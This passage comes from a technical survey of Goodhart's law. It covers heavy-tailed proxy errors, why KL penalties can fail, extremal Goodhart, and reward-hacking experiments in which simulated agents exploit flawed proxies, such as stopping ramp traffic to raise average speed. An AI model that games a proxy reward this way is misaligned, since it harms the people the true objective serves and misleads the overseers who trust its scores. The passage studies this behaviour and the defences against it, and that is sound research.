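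Shapira and colleagues also show that the total change is exactly the covariance, under the starting distribution, between the property and exp(λP), divided by Z. At high pressure, the exponential makes the highest rewards dominate, so agreement can increase even if agreeing answers receive lower rewards on average, provided that a few of them receive very high rewards.

### Why the covariance can stay constant while the correlation falls

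For normal variables, the covariance stays constant. Multiplying the standard normal density exp(−p²/2) by exp(λp) gives, apart from a constant, exp(−(p − λ)²/2), which is the same bell curve moved to the right by λ. The target is still ρP plus an independent remainder, so its mean moves to ρλ and its covariance with the proxy is still ρ. Each extra unit of pressure therefore raises the expected target by ρ, regardless of λ. The KL divergence from the starting distribution is λ²/2, so the expected target is ρ√(2 × KL).

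The correlation in the table falls because a threshold keeps only a narrow range of scores, whereas reweighting shifts the whole distribution and preserves its spread. Reweighting with λ = 2.37 gives the same mean score as keeping the items above 2, and the same mean target, 1.90, but the correlation is 0.8 in the reweighted distribution and 0.41 among the items above 2. A low correlation among the top scorers is therefore no evidence that further selection will stop helping.

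The expected target can keep rising even if the target itself isn't normal. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that with independent normal error, and a target that has upper and lower limits, it never falls as N increases in best-of-N selection. The covariance identity explains why. Let the error have variance σ². The probability density of a score s for an item with target t is proportional to

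exp(−(s − t)²/2σ²) = exp(−s²/2σ²) × exp(−t²/2σ²) × exp(st/σ²).

Only the last factor depends on both the score and the target. Raising the score therefore reweights the possible targets exponentially, with the target in place of the proxy and s/σ² in place of λ. The expected target changes with the score at a rate equal to the target's variance at that score, divided by σ². Variance can't be negative, so the expected target never falls as the score rises.

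Suppose half the answers are correct (t = 1) and half are wrong (t = 0), and the error has a standard deviation of 1. At a score of 0.5, an answer is correct with probability 0.5, and this probability rises by 0.25 per point of score. At a score of 3.5, the probability is 0.95 and rises by only 0.045 per point, because it is already close to its maximum of 1.

This guarantee can fail when the error is heavy-tailed, or when it is normal but its size depends on the target. If the worst items have the largest errors, very high scores come mostly from bad items with large positive errors. Gui and colleagues show that best-of-N can then do worse than picking an answer at random.

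A positive covariance at the start can also turn negative without any error in the proxy, if the target itself falls once the proxy is high enough. Let the proxy P be standard normal and the target be 4P − P², which rises until P = 2 and then falls. The correlation at the start is 0.94. Reweighting moves the mean of the proxy to λ, where the covariance is 4 − 2λ. The expected target rises from −1 to a peak of 3 at λ = 2, returns to −1 at λ = 4, and then keeps falling without limit. This proxy does far worse under strong selection than the one in the normal example, where selection never does harm even though the correlation at the start is only 0.8.

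### One phenomenon or several

The effect has several names. In regression to the mean, items that are extreme on one measure tend to be less extreme on another. In the optimiser's curse, the highest-scoring option tends to turn out worse than its score. In auctions this is called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

One view is that these are all the same thing. Manheim and Garrabrant give "Tails come apart" as another name for regressional Goodhart. Lewis notes that the ellipse shows the winner's curse if its axes are estimated and actual effects, and regression to the mean if they are performance at two different times. In the normal model, all of them follow from one equation, T = ρP plus an independent remainder.

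A commenter on Lewis's essay objected that "regression to the mean" only redescribes the observation. Regression occurs both in repeated coin flips and in the inheritance of height, but for different reasons, so the name explains neither. Lewis's account of the other factors that affect an outcome does explain why the tails diverge.

Keeping the names apart is also useful in practice, because one effect can occur without another. Suppose ten options are all worth exactly 0, and we score them with a normal error of standard deviation 1. The highest score averages 1.54, so the optimiser's curse is severe, but choosing that option loses nothing because the others are no better. In the earlier example, an admissions office could multiply every exam score by 0.64, which turns 2.5 into 1.6, the applicant's expected ability. The scores would no longer overstate the ability of the people it chose,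 but the ranking would be the same, so the office would admit the same applicants and fall just as far short of the best possible group.

Reducing that shortfall requires a better measure. For example, averaging two exams with independent errors would raise the correlation from 0.8 to 0.88 and cut the shortfall from 20% to 12%. Rescaling does improve the choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a second applicant scored 4 on a cruder exam whose error has a standard deviation of 2. The right multiplier for that exam is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so this applicant's expected ability is 0.8, half that of the applicant who scored 2.5 on the better exam.

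## Rare large errors: when harder selection stops helping or does harm

When exam scores contained a normally distributed error, stricter selection always raised the average ability of the chosen applicants. That result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. With a different error distribution, strict selection can lose everything that milder selection gained, even if the proxy is still the target plus an independent error.

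### Light and heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls the distribution of an error X heavy-tailed if Pr(X > x), the probability that the error exceeds x, falls more slowly than any exponential as x increases. This means that exp(tx) × Pr(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t. Power laws such as 1/x³ are heavy-tailed, and normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

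Suppose the target is standard normal, and the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. The error alone exceeds 10 with probability 10⁻³, and the target alone does so with probability about 10⁻²³. Almost every item with a proxy score above 10 therefore scores that high because of a large error.

A very strict threshold barely distinguishes one ordinary target from another, so the expected target of the selected items returns to the average of the whole pool. To score above 10, an item with a target of 0 needs an error above 10, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000. An item with a target of 1 needs an error above 9, which has a probability of 1 in 729. The better item is only 1.37 times as likely to pass, and at a threshold of 100 it is only 1.03 times as likely. If the error were normal with the same variance, the better item would be about 350,000 times as likely to pass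 the threshold of 10.

| Keep items scoring above | Share kept | Mean target, error with a 1/x³ tail | Mean target for the same share, normal error of equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 9.5% | 1.28 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 2.8% | 1.11 | 1.74 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.77 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 0.11% | 0.31 | 2.53 |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.03 | 3.74 |

Both proxies have a correlation of 0.76 with the target over the whole pool, so the correlation doesn't distinguish them. Under mild selection, the proxy with the heavy-tailed error does slightly better, because half of the error's values lie between 1 and 1.26 and hardly affect the ranking. But keeping the top 1% by that proxy gives a worse average on the target than keeping the top 30%.

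### Conditions for failure and success

Kwa and Thomas (2023), in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, prove that the expected target returns to its average under three conditions, assuming that target and error are independent. The target must have a finite mean. The error must be subexponential, which means that for two independent errors

Pr(X₁ + X₂ > x) / Pr(X > x) → 2 as x grows.

For large x, the probability that at least one of two errors exceeds x is about 2 × Pr(X > x). The condition therefore means that a very large total almost always comes from one very large error rather than two moderate ones. Finally, the target's tail must be lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor, meaning that for some p above 1, tᵖ × Pr(T > t) / Pr(X > t) tends to zero as t grows.

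If the target's tail is only slightly lighter than the error's, harder selection still raises the average target value of the selected items. Suppose the error's tail is 1/x³ and the target's is 1/x^3.5. Then about 1 in √t of the items that score above t have a target value near t. These items add about √t to the average, so it keeps rising with t, even though most of the selected items have large errors.

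The proof divides the targets into regions. Very negative targets are rare and need even larger errors to pass selection. Among targets near the average, the error's tail is so flat that selection leaves their distribution almost unchanged. Moderately large targets rarely coincide with moderately large errors. In the example, fewer than 1 in 5,000 of the items that score above 10 have a target above 4. Targets large enough to pass with almost no help from the error are even rarer.

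Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, meaning that optimisation achieves no more than doing nothing, not that the outcome is a disaster. If the errors are independent of the target, selection can't push the target's average below what it would be without selection. For any fixed error, the total passes a threshold only when the target passes that threshold minus the error, and keeping only those cases can't lower the target's average. The same holds when we average over all the errors.

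Kwa and Thomas require that Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) tends to zero as t grows, so an error above t becomes less and less likely to exceed t + 1. Harder selection then raises the expected target without limit, provided the target is independent of the error and has a finite mean and no upper bound. Normal errors satisfy the condition on X.

Exponential errors give a result between the other two. If the error X satisfies Pr(X > x) = exp(−x), raising an item's target value by one unit multiplies its chance of passing by e (about 2.7) at every high threshold. For a standard normal target, the mean among the selected items therefore levels off at 1. Gui and colleagues prove a general version for targets with upper and lower limits. As the score rises, the target's distribution approaches the original one reweighted by exp(λ × target), where λ is the rate at which the logarithm of the error's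 density falls at extreme values. If λ is infinite, as for normal errors, the expected target approaches its maximum. If λ is positive and finite, it levels off below the maximum, and if λ is zero, it returns to its original average.

These are limits, and the selection used in practice may be too mild to approach them. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-N selection with N up to 512 and errors from Student's t-distribution, whose tail is a power law with an adjustable exponent. With exponents from 2.5 to 6, the target rose and then fell as N increased. With an exponent of 30, it was still rising at N = 512, although it must eventually return to its average too. A finite test therefore can't rule out a later fall, but the fall may not occur at any practical N, even when the tail is known to be heavy.

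### Correlation that survives, vanishes or turns negative

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) classify the outcomes by the correlation between proxy and target among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation falls to zero and strong if it becomes negative. In their main cases, the error is independent of the target.

| Target | Error | Correlation among the top scorers | Mean target |
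|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | Approaches 1 | Rises without limit |
| Normal | Normal | Falls slowly to 0 | Rises without limit |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | 0 beyond some threshold | Levels off |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Turns negative, then approaches 0 | Rises, then falls back to the average |

The exponential case is simple because the exponential distribution is memoryless, meaning that the expected further excess is the same however large an error already is. Among items that score above 1, the amount by which an item exceeds the threshold is therefore independent of its target. If the error averages 0.1, the mean target of these items is 0.90, and stricter selection does not change it.

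With a power law, the expected excess over a threshold grows with the threshold, which can make the correlation between score and target negative among the selected items. Suppose the probability that an error exceeds x falls as 1/x³, so that errors above x average 1.5x. Among items that score above 10, those with a target of 0 have errors above 10 and score 15 on average. Those with a target of 1 have errors above 9, which average 13.5, so they score 14.5 on average. Because the better items score lower on average, raising the threshold removes a larger share of them and lowers the mean target.

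El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from the case of a bounded target and a power-law error. If the overall correlation is ρ, selecting a share smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. By this rule, a correlation of 0.9 is too low for keeping fewer than about half of the candidates, and keeping the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule doesn't carry over to other targets. In the example with a normal target, its limit would be the top 87%, but the mean target was still rising when the share fell below 10%. In another case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, where both target and error follow power laws, the harm began only at about 1 item in 4 million, while the rule's limit would be 1 in 256.

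They also simulate a recommender system whose users come to prefer whatever it shows them. The proxy underestimates how strongly this happens but is otherwise correct. Across 100,000 versions of the system, proxy and target had a correlation of about 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score scored 986 on the target, while the best version scored 56,539. This is one simplified model with hand-picked parameters, but the proxy's error came from an ordinary design mistake rather than added random noise.

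### Dropping independence

Majka and El-Mhamdi allow the error to depend on the target and classify outcomes mainly by the target's expected value, which changes some of the labels. El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify a uniform target with an independent power-law error as a strong case, because the correlation turns negative. Under Majka and El-Mhamdi's 2025 definitions it is a weak case, because the target ends at its average rather than its minimum.

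There is no Goodhart effect when the target follows a power law and the error has a lighter tail, because the proxy stays correlated with the target and the target rises without limit. The uniform target that levels off at 0.90 is another case of a weak Goodhart effect.

Majka and El-Mhamdi illustrate the benign outcome with a target and error that are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high threshold m, the expected target is about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). If the target has the larger variance, this expectation rises without limit as m increases, even though the correlation between proxy and target among the top scorers tends to zero. The outcome therefore stays benign under this kind of dependence between target and error.

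It does change the size of the gain, but whether the gain grows or shrinks depends on what we hold fixed. In the exam example, a = 1 and b = 0.5625. A covariance of −0.3, meaning that abler applicants tend to have worse luck, raises the expected ability per point of score from 0.64 to 0.73. But high scores also become rarer, and the correlation between score and ability falls from 0.80 to 0.71. A university that admits a fixed share of applicants would therefore choose a less able group.

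Their example of the strong outcome draws the target from an exponential distribution with mean 1. In one version, an item with target g has an error above x with probability exp(−g(x³ − 1)), for x above 1. Averaged over all targets, this is 1/x³, the same tail as before, but items with lower targets are now more likely to have large errors. Among items with an error above 10, the expected target is 1/1,000, close to the minimum of 0, compared with 1 if the error were independent of the target.

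A lighter tail makes this example worse. If the error's overall tail were 1/x², the expected target among items with an error above 10 would be 1/100. When large errors are rarer, only an item with an even lower target is likely to produce one. So heavier tails do more damage when errors are independent, but not in general.

If the target has no lower limit, strict selection can do unlimited harm even when the proxy is unbiased and equally precise for good and bad items. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the target, but its tail is heavier when the target is lower. As the selection threshold rises, the expected target value of the selected items falls towards minus infinity.

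### Why a KL penalty may not help

Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise the proxy by any amount while keeping its KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily small.

Suppose that under the reference policy the proxy exceeds x with probability 1/x³. Outputs with a proxy value above M then have probability q = 1/M³. A new policy raises their total probability to α and otherwise keeps the reference policy's proportions. Its KL divergence is

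α log(α/q) + (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(1 − q)),

which is close to α(log(α/q) − 1) when α is small but much larger than q. Now set α = 1/√M. The average proxy rises by roughly M × 1/√M = √M or more, and the cost is about (2.5 log M − 1)/√M, which tends to zero. With an exponential tail, q is exp(−M), so log(α/q) is close to M and the cost is about √M, the same as the gain.

| M | How often the policy exceeds M | Rise in proxy, at least about | KL cost, 1/x³ tail | KL cost, exponential tail |
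|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 1 time in 100 | 100 | 0.22 | 100 |
| 10⁶ | 1 time in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.034 | 1,000 |
| 10⁸ | 1 time in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.0045 | 10,000 |

With the heavy tail, the proxy minus the penalty has no maximum, however large the penalty weight. If the target is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence can't change the target's expected value much, even as the proxy's grows very large. The result carries over to language models if the reward depends only on the finished text, because next-token probabilities can be chosen to produce any distribution over texts.

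Light tails with independent errors give the opposite result. If β is the penalty weight, the optimal policy's exponential weights, exp(proxy/β), equal exp(target/β) × exp(error/β), and the second factor has no effect on the distribution of an independent target. The expected target is therefore exactly what it would be if developers optimised the target itself with the same β. Kwa and colleagues prove that it rises without limit as β approaches zero, provided the target has no upper limit. (Strictly, the tails must be lighter than exponential, because with an exponential tail no optimal policy exists once β is small enough.)

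The heavy-tailed result shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy and the KL divergence will more likely both grow during training, which might improve the target. They worry more about a fixed KL budget, because rare extreme outputs can raise the proxy without limit within that budget, while a light-tailed target can rise only by a limited amount.

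These policies could be hard to recognise, since they copy the reference policy almost all the time. A commenter on the blog post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* objected that a policy could learn such outputs only by encountering them in training, and that rewards large enough to matter would be easy to spot as outliers. The reply accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult". As a remedy, the blog post also suggests capping how much more likely any action can be under the trained policy than under the reference policy.

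*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with Rényi divergences, which penalise large increases in probability more heavily. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average of π/π₀ over outputs of the trained policy π, where π₀ is the reference policy. For the policy in the table, it is about 2 log M, or 18 at M = 10⁴, compared with a KL divergence of 0.22. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the rise in the proxy if the reward's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−xᶿ) for some positive θ. This bound applies to the proxy and doesn't guarantee any improvement in the target.

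They also trained a small language model on rewards raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the original signs. This makes the tail heavier without changing the ranking of any two answers. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, whereas with Rényi penalties it levelled off. Best-of-N selection would have chosen the same answers either way, because it uses only the ranking. So training with a KL penalty depends on the tail of the reward's numerical values, but best-of-N depends on how good the top-ranked answers are.

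### How heavy the tails of reward models are

There are only finitely many texts up to a given length, so a reward model's scores for them cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. In practice, it matters whether the scores behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range an optimiser can reach.

Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens each. They also used the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous.

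Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences with high rewards. The best one scored only 2.24, and the Llama model was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The theorem requires enormous gains in reward at a small KL divergence. This search found the opposite, although a better one might find higher rewards.

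Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise report that rewards from open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. But they then trained a policy to attack a reward model with meaningless token sequences. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the resulting rewards was heavier than a normal distribution's, and a Rényi penalty made it less heavy. Optimisation can therefore produce extreme rewards that would almost never appear in samples from the reference policy.

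For best-of-N, Gui and colleagues directly measured the quality of the top-ranked answers on 65 combinations of a task and a reward model. In just six of them, all in code generation, the answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than the average answer.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) also estimates the tail of the reward for each prompt and selects less aggressively when the tail is heavy. But it scales rewards to between 0 and 1 and calls the tail heavy when many answers score close to the maximum, so its results aren't evidence about rare, enormous errors.

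### Errors that depend on the target and on the optimiser

The main objection to these models is that real errors are unlikely to be independent of the target. The features that mislead a reward model may also make an answer worse. Kwa and colleagues accept that independence seems to fail in practice. They think this explains why researchers have seen the true reward fall under strong optimisation even though reward models look light-tailed. If the errors were light-tailed and independent of the target, the true reward shouldn't fall.

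They also show that it isn't enough to assume an unbiased, light-tailed error. If the target is standard normal and an independent normal error has a standard deviation of 2, stricter selection raises the expected target without limit. Removing the error for every target outside the range from −1 to 1 makes the proxy more accurate, but very high scores then come almost entirely from items within that range, because only they can have a large error. The expected target now approaches a limit, which is 1 because within the range a higher target still makes passing the threshold much more likely. (Kwa and colleagues incorrectly give the limit as 0.) Selection worked with the independent error partly because good items were as likely to be overrated as mediocre ones.

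The results that don't assume independence only partly answer the objection. Neither the theorem that a heavy-tailed proxy can be increased at little KL divergence nor the result that a light-tailed target barely changes at a tiny KL divergence assumes independence. For threshold selection, Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse two specific forms of dependence and leave open the case where target and error are both heavy-tailed. Their examples, together with El-Mhamdi and Hoang's, show that almost any outcome is possible. The outcome depends on how good the items with the largest errors are, which the error's overall distribution doesn't determine.

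The error may also depend on the optimiser. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that a deployed recommender changes its users, so its error after deployment may have a heavier tail than tests on fixed data suggest. They call this part of their argument speculative. Zhang and colleagues' attack on a reward model is a more direct example, because the policy learned to produce the extreme rewards.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude from such results that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They argue that developers can't know the error's tail or locate the breaking point in advance, and they call for a limit on optimisation. The theorems don't support the claim about the default. Not knowing the tail is no evidence that it is heavy, and even a heavy tail only returns the target to its average if the errors are independent. For the target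 to fall below its average, the largest errors must fall on bad items, which developers would have to establish separately.

The claim about the breaking point has better support. Gui and colleagues prove that if two proxies differ only in the quality of their top-scoring fraction δ of answers, their best-of-N results differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ times the range of the target. For example, if the top 1 in 10,000 answers are bad, a test with N = 100 can reveal a difference of at most 1% of that range, but at N = 10,000 the difference could be as large as 63%.

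## Outside the tested range: tall basketball players and simulated traffic

Height helps in basketball, so a scout who knew nothing else about two people should pick the taller one. But Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres (8 feet 11 inches), would have struggled to play. The pituitary disorder that caused his height also left him needing leg braces, and he had little feeling in his legs and feet. Garrabrant uses this case to illustrate extremal Goodhart, a failure that occurs because the relation between proxy and target differs at extreme values.

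A scout who picks players by height also runs into regressional Goodhart. A random seven-footer probably plays worse than a much shorter star, because height leaves out skill. But among ordinary people, taller ones still play better on average, and with enough data the scout could estimate the average ability at each height. The scout could not predict Wadlow's ability from any amount of this data, because nobody in the sample has his condition.

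A limit on what is possible can have the same effect as a disorder. Take a proxy P and a target T that are both standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and suppose that only items with P² + T² ≤ 25 can exist. An item with P = 5 must then have T = 0.

| Proxy score | Mean target with the limit | Mean target without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 2.39 | 2.40 |
| 3.7 | 2.70 | 2.96 |
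| 4 | 2.59 | 3.20 |
| 4.5 | 1.98 | 3.60 |
| 4.9 | 0.88 | 3.92 |
| 5 | 0 | 4.00 |

Up to a score of 3, the two columns are almost identical. Fewer than 1 item in 100,000 scores above 4, so a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly miss the fall. Selecting strongly enough to reach the highest possible score would yield an item no better than average.

### A model that is too simple, and a change of regime

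Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two kinds. In the first, which they call model insufficiency, one rule connects proxy and target everywhere, but the proxy simplifies it. They write the proxy as

P(s) = T(s) + E(s),

where the error E depends on the state s and is small in the states people have observed. For example, let the target be x − x³/300 and the proxy be x. While x is between 0 and 2, the proxy is wrong by at most 0.03. But the target peaks at 6.7 when x is 10, returns to 0 at about 17 and is −6.7 at 20.

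Here, more data from the ordinary range could in principle reveal the error, because the cubic term is present there too. But if each measurement of the target had noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, detecting the curve between 0 and 2 would take roughly 100,000 measurements.

In the second kind, a change of regime, a different rule applies beyond some point a:

T = P + b if P ≤ a, and T = P + c if P > a.

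Data from below a determine b but not c. With a = 10, b = 0 and c = −8, pushing the proxy just past 10 lowers the target from 10 to about 2, and the target doesn't get back to 10 until the proxy reaches 18. The target's slope is 1 on both sides of the jump, so an optimiser that rechecked the gradients at every step would find perfect agreement before and after it.

A proxy may fail outside the tested range because the measurement becomes inaccurate or because the underlying relation changes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds its design limit, so a given reading goes with more damage than usual. The relation between wind speed and height also changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, even if the instrument is working perfectly. Wadlow's case is of this second kind, because a different process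 produced his height.

### More capable agents, worse results

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents do more damage when given a flawed proxy. They built four simulated environments and defined nine proxies across them: the environments were traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, some replaced a goal with a related quantity, and some measured the goal over too small an area or too short a time. They varied the agents' capability by changing network size, action precision, observation noise and training length.

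With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once capability passed a threshold, so results from weaker agents would have given little warning.

In one of the traffic tasks, cars from a ramp merge onto a highway. A model of human driving controls most of the cars, and the trained agent controls the rest. The target penalises average commute time, while the proxy rewards average speed. Agents with small networks merged onto the highway, but agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp. This kept the highway clear and raised the average speed, but left the cars on the ramp waiting indefinitely. Pan and colleagues judged 7 of the 23 policies from this task to be problematic.

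A made-up example shows how average speed and average journey time can both rise. Suppose 40 cars are on a 1.5-kilometre stretch of highway and 5 are on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, everyone drives at 15 metres per second and takes 100 seconds. If the first ramp car stops, the highway cars drive at 20 metres per second and take 75 seconds, and the ramp cars don't move. The average speed rises from 15 to 17.8 metres per second, but the average journey has lasted at least 133 seconds after ten minutes and at least 467 seconds after an hour.

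Under ordinary driving, average speed is a good guide to commute time. Over a distance d, the average time is approximately

(d / average speed) × (1 + variance of speeds / average speed²).

If speeds vary around 15 metres per second with a standard deviation of 1.5, the second factor is 1.01, so leaving out the spread of speeds changes the estimated average time by only about 1%. But a stationary car makes the average time grow without limit, however fast the others go. This is model insufficiency because the same rule connects speed and time throughout, but the proxy omits a term that is usually tiny.

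Laidlaw and colleagues later trained agents in the same kind of simulation. On the target, a policy that imitates human driving scored −2,280. A policy trained on the proxy scored −57,380, about 25 times as bad, and one trained on the target scored −930. The last two scores are medians over five runs; the imitation policy is fixed. According to Liu and colleagues, who used the same environment, both rewards also contain terms for acceleration and for the gaps between cars, with equal weights, so the rewards differ only in that the proxy replaces commute time with speed.

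### Judging a proxy by ordinary behaviour

Almost every proxy is hackable under the strict definition, so that definition can't distinguish average speed from a proxy that nobody would consider. Laidlaw and colleagues instead base their definition of reward hacking on how people choose proxies. A designer imagines typical behaviour, here human driving, and picks a reward that tracks the target under that behaviour. Their definition therefore requires a positive correlation, r, between the proxy and target rewards under a reference policy.

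This condition excludes cases such as a "proxy" equal to minus the target. Optimising it would do harm, but nobody had a reason to trust it. The definition also allows the proxy to be wrong by any amount in states the reference policy never reaches, such as the one with the stopped car.

In the traffic task, Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation under the human-driving policy. Pan and colleagues had reported a negative correlation for their merging task, the only negative one among their cases. Both results can be right, because the correlation depends on which driving policy is used to compute it.

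### A lower bound on the true improvement

The correlation leads to a guarantee. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their means under the reference policy, and call the results z_P and z_T. Let p be a new policy's gain on the proxy in these units, and t its gain on the target. As before, D is the chi-squared divergence between the new policy's visits μ′ and the reference policy's visits μ, both scaled to add up to 1:

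D = Σ (μ′ − μ)² / μ,

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

t ≥ (p − √(1 − r²) × √D) / r.

The proof uses e = z_P − r z_T, the part of the proxy that the target doesn't explain. Under the reference policy, e has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². Switching to the new policy changes the average of e by Σ e(μ′ − μ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is at most the standard deviation of e times √D. The change also equals p − rt, so p − rt ≤ √(1 − r²) × √D. Solving for t gives the bound.

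To see it at work, simplify the traffic to three situations.

| Situation | Share of time under the reference policy | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic flows freely | 49.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Traffic is slow | 49.5% | −1 | −1 |
| A car blocks the ramp | 1% | 2 | −4 |

The correlation is 0.84, so √(1 − r²) is about 0.55. One new policy turns some of the slow traffic into free-flowing traffic, so the shares become 70%, 29% and 1%. Another always blocks the ramp.

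| Policy | Proxy gain, p | Divergence, D | Guaranteed target gain | Actual target gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More free-flowing traffic | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Ramp always blocked | 1.95 | 99 | −4.16 | −3.70 |

The proxy favours blocking the ramp by a wide margin. The bound reverses that order because the reference policy blocks the ramp only 1% of the time, which makes D large. A designer who knows r and how often the two policies visit each situation could calculate both guarantees without knowing the target's value in each one.

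For a given D, a better proxy (one with a higher r) has a higher maximum guaranteed gain, even though the formula divides by r. By Cauchy–Schwarz again, p can never exceed √D, so the guaranteed gain is at most √D times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, which rises with r. The guaranteed gain is positive only if p/√D is greater than √(1 − r²).

| Correlation, r | Smallest p/√D that guarantees a gain | Largest guaranteed gain, as a multiple of √D |
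|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.87 |

With a correlation of 0.3, a policy must achieve at least 95% of the largest proxy gain conceivable at its distance from the reference policy. This condition has the same form as Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, except that it gives more weight to distance where the reference policy rarely goes.

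### Penalising visits instead of actions

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training method that maximises the proxy minus a coefficient times √D. The usual KL penalty compares action probabilities, and they prove that no penalty based only on these can guarantee an improvement in general. Small changes in action can add up to large changes in where the agent spends its time.

Suppose an agent starts in a good state 99.5% of the time and in a bad one otherwise. At each step it leaves the good state with probability 1%, and it never returns. With a discount factor of 0.99, it spends half of its discounted time in the good state. If the probability of leaving rises to 2%, that share falls to a third. Yet the KL divergence between the two action distributions in the good state is only 0.004. Similarly, in the glucose simulation, giving slightly less insulin at each step led to glucose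 levels far outside the healthy range.

The experiments used a language model and four simulated environments. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political damage caused by lockdowns. In the glucose simulation, it gave the cost of insulin more weight than the patient's health. The fourth environment was a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. There, the proxy also rewarded the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The table shows the median target reward over five runs, where higher is better.

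| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with KL penalty on actions | Proxy with chi-squared penalty on visits | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

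Optimising the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy in all four environments, and the penalty on visits prevented this in each of them. In the traffic and glucose simulations, that penalty also achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement from training on the target, but in the pandemic simulation it achieved only about a tenth. The penalty on actions worked almost as well in traffic, but barely helped or slightly hurt in the pandemic and glucose simulations.

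Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training to produce reward hacking when no penalty was applied, so these environments don't show how common reward hacking is. They also tried several coefficients for each penalty and reported the one that did best on the target. Liu and colleagues object that a designer who can't measure the target couldn't make that choice.

In the traffic simulation, the score depended heavily on the coefficient of the visit penalty. At 0.00001, the median score was −54,350. Doubling the coefficient raised the median to −1,350, but the standard deviation across runs was about 30,000, so some runs still went very badly. Doubling it again gave −1,150 with little variation. Setting the coefficient too high did much less harm than setting it too low, since 0.0002 still gave −1,850, better than the reference policy.

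The theory gives the coefficient as √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. In traffic that standard deviation was 0.0002, so the best coefficient, 0.00004, corresponds to a correlation of 0.98. Assuming a correlation of 0.9 would have given a coefficient of about 0.00009 and probably lost little. With an assumed correlation of 0.999, the coefficient would have been about 0.000009, and the car would probably have stopped on the ramp.

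### The worst target with the same correlation

Liu and colleagues calculate the exact worst case over all targets with correlation r, which is the formula rp − √(1 − r²) × √(D − p²) from the discussion of linear rewards. It is tighter than the earlier bound because it penalizes the policy only for the distance perpendicular to the proxy, whereas the earlier proof penalizes the whole distance √D, including the part p that lies along the proxy.

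In the three-situation example, it raises the guarantee for the policy with more free-flowing traffic from 0.21 to 0.29. For the blocked ramp, it gives −3.70, which equals the actual result. The two match because, with three situations, only two standardised targets have the required correlation with the proxy, and the true target is the worse of the two for the blocked ramp.

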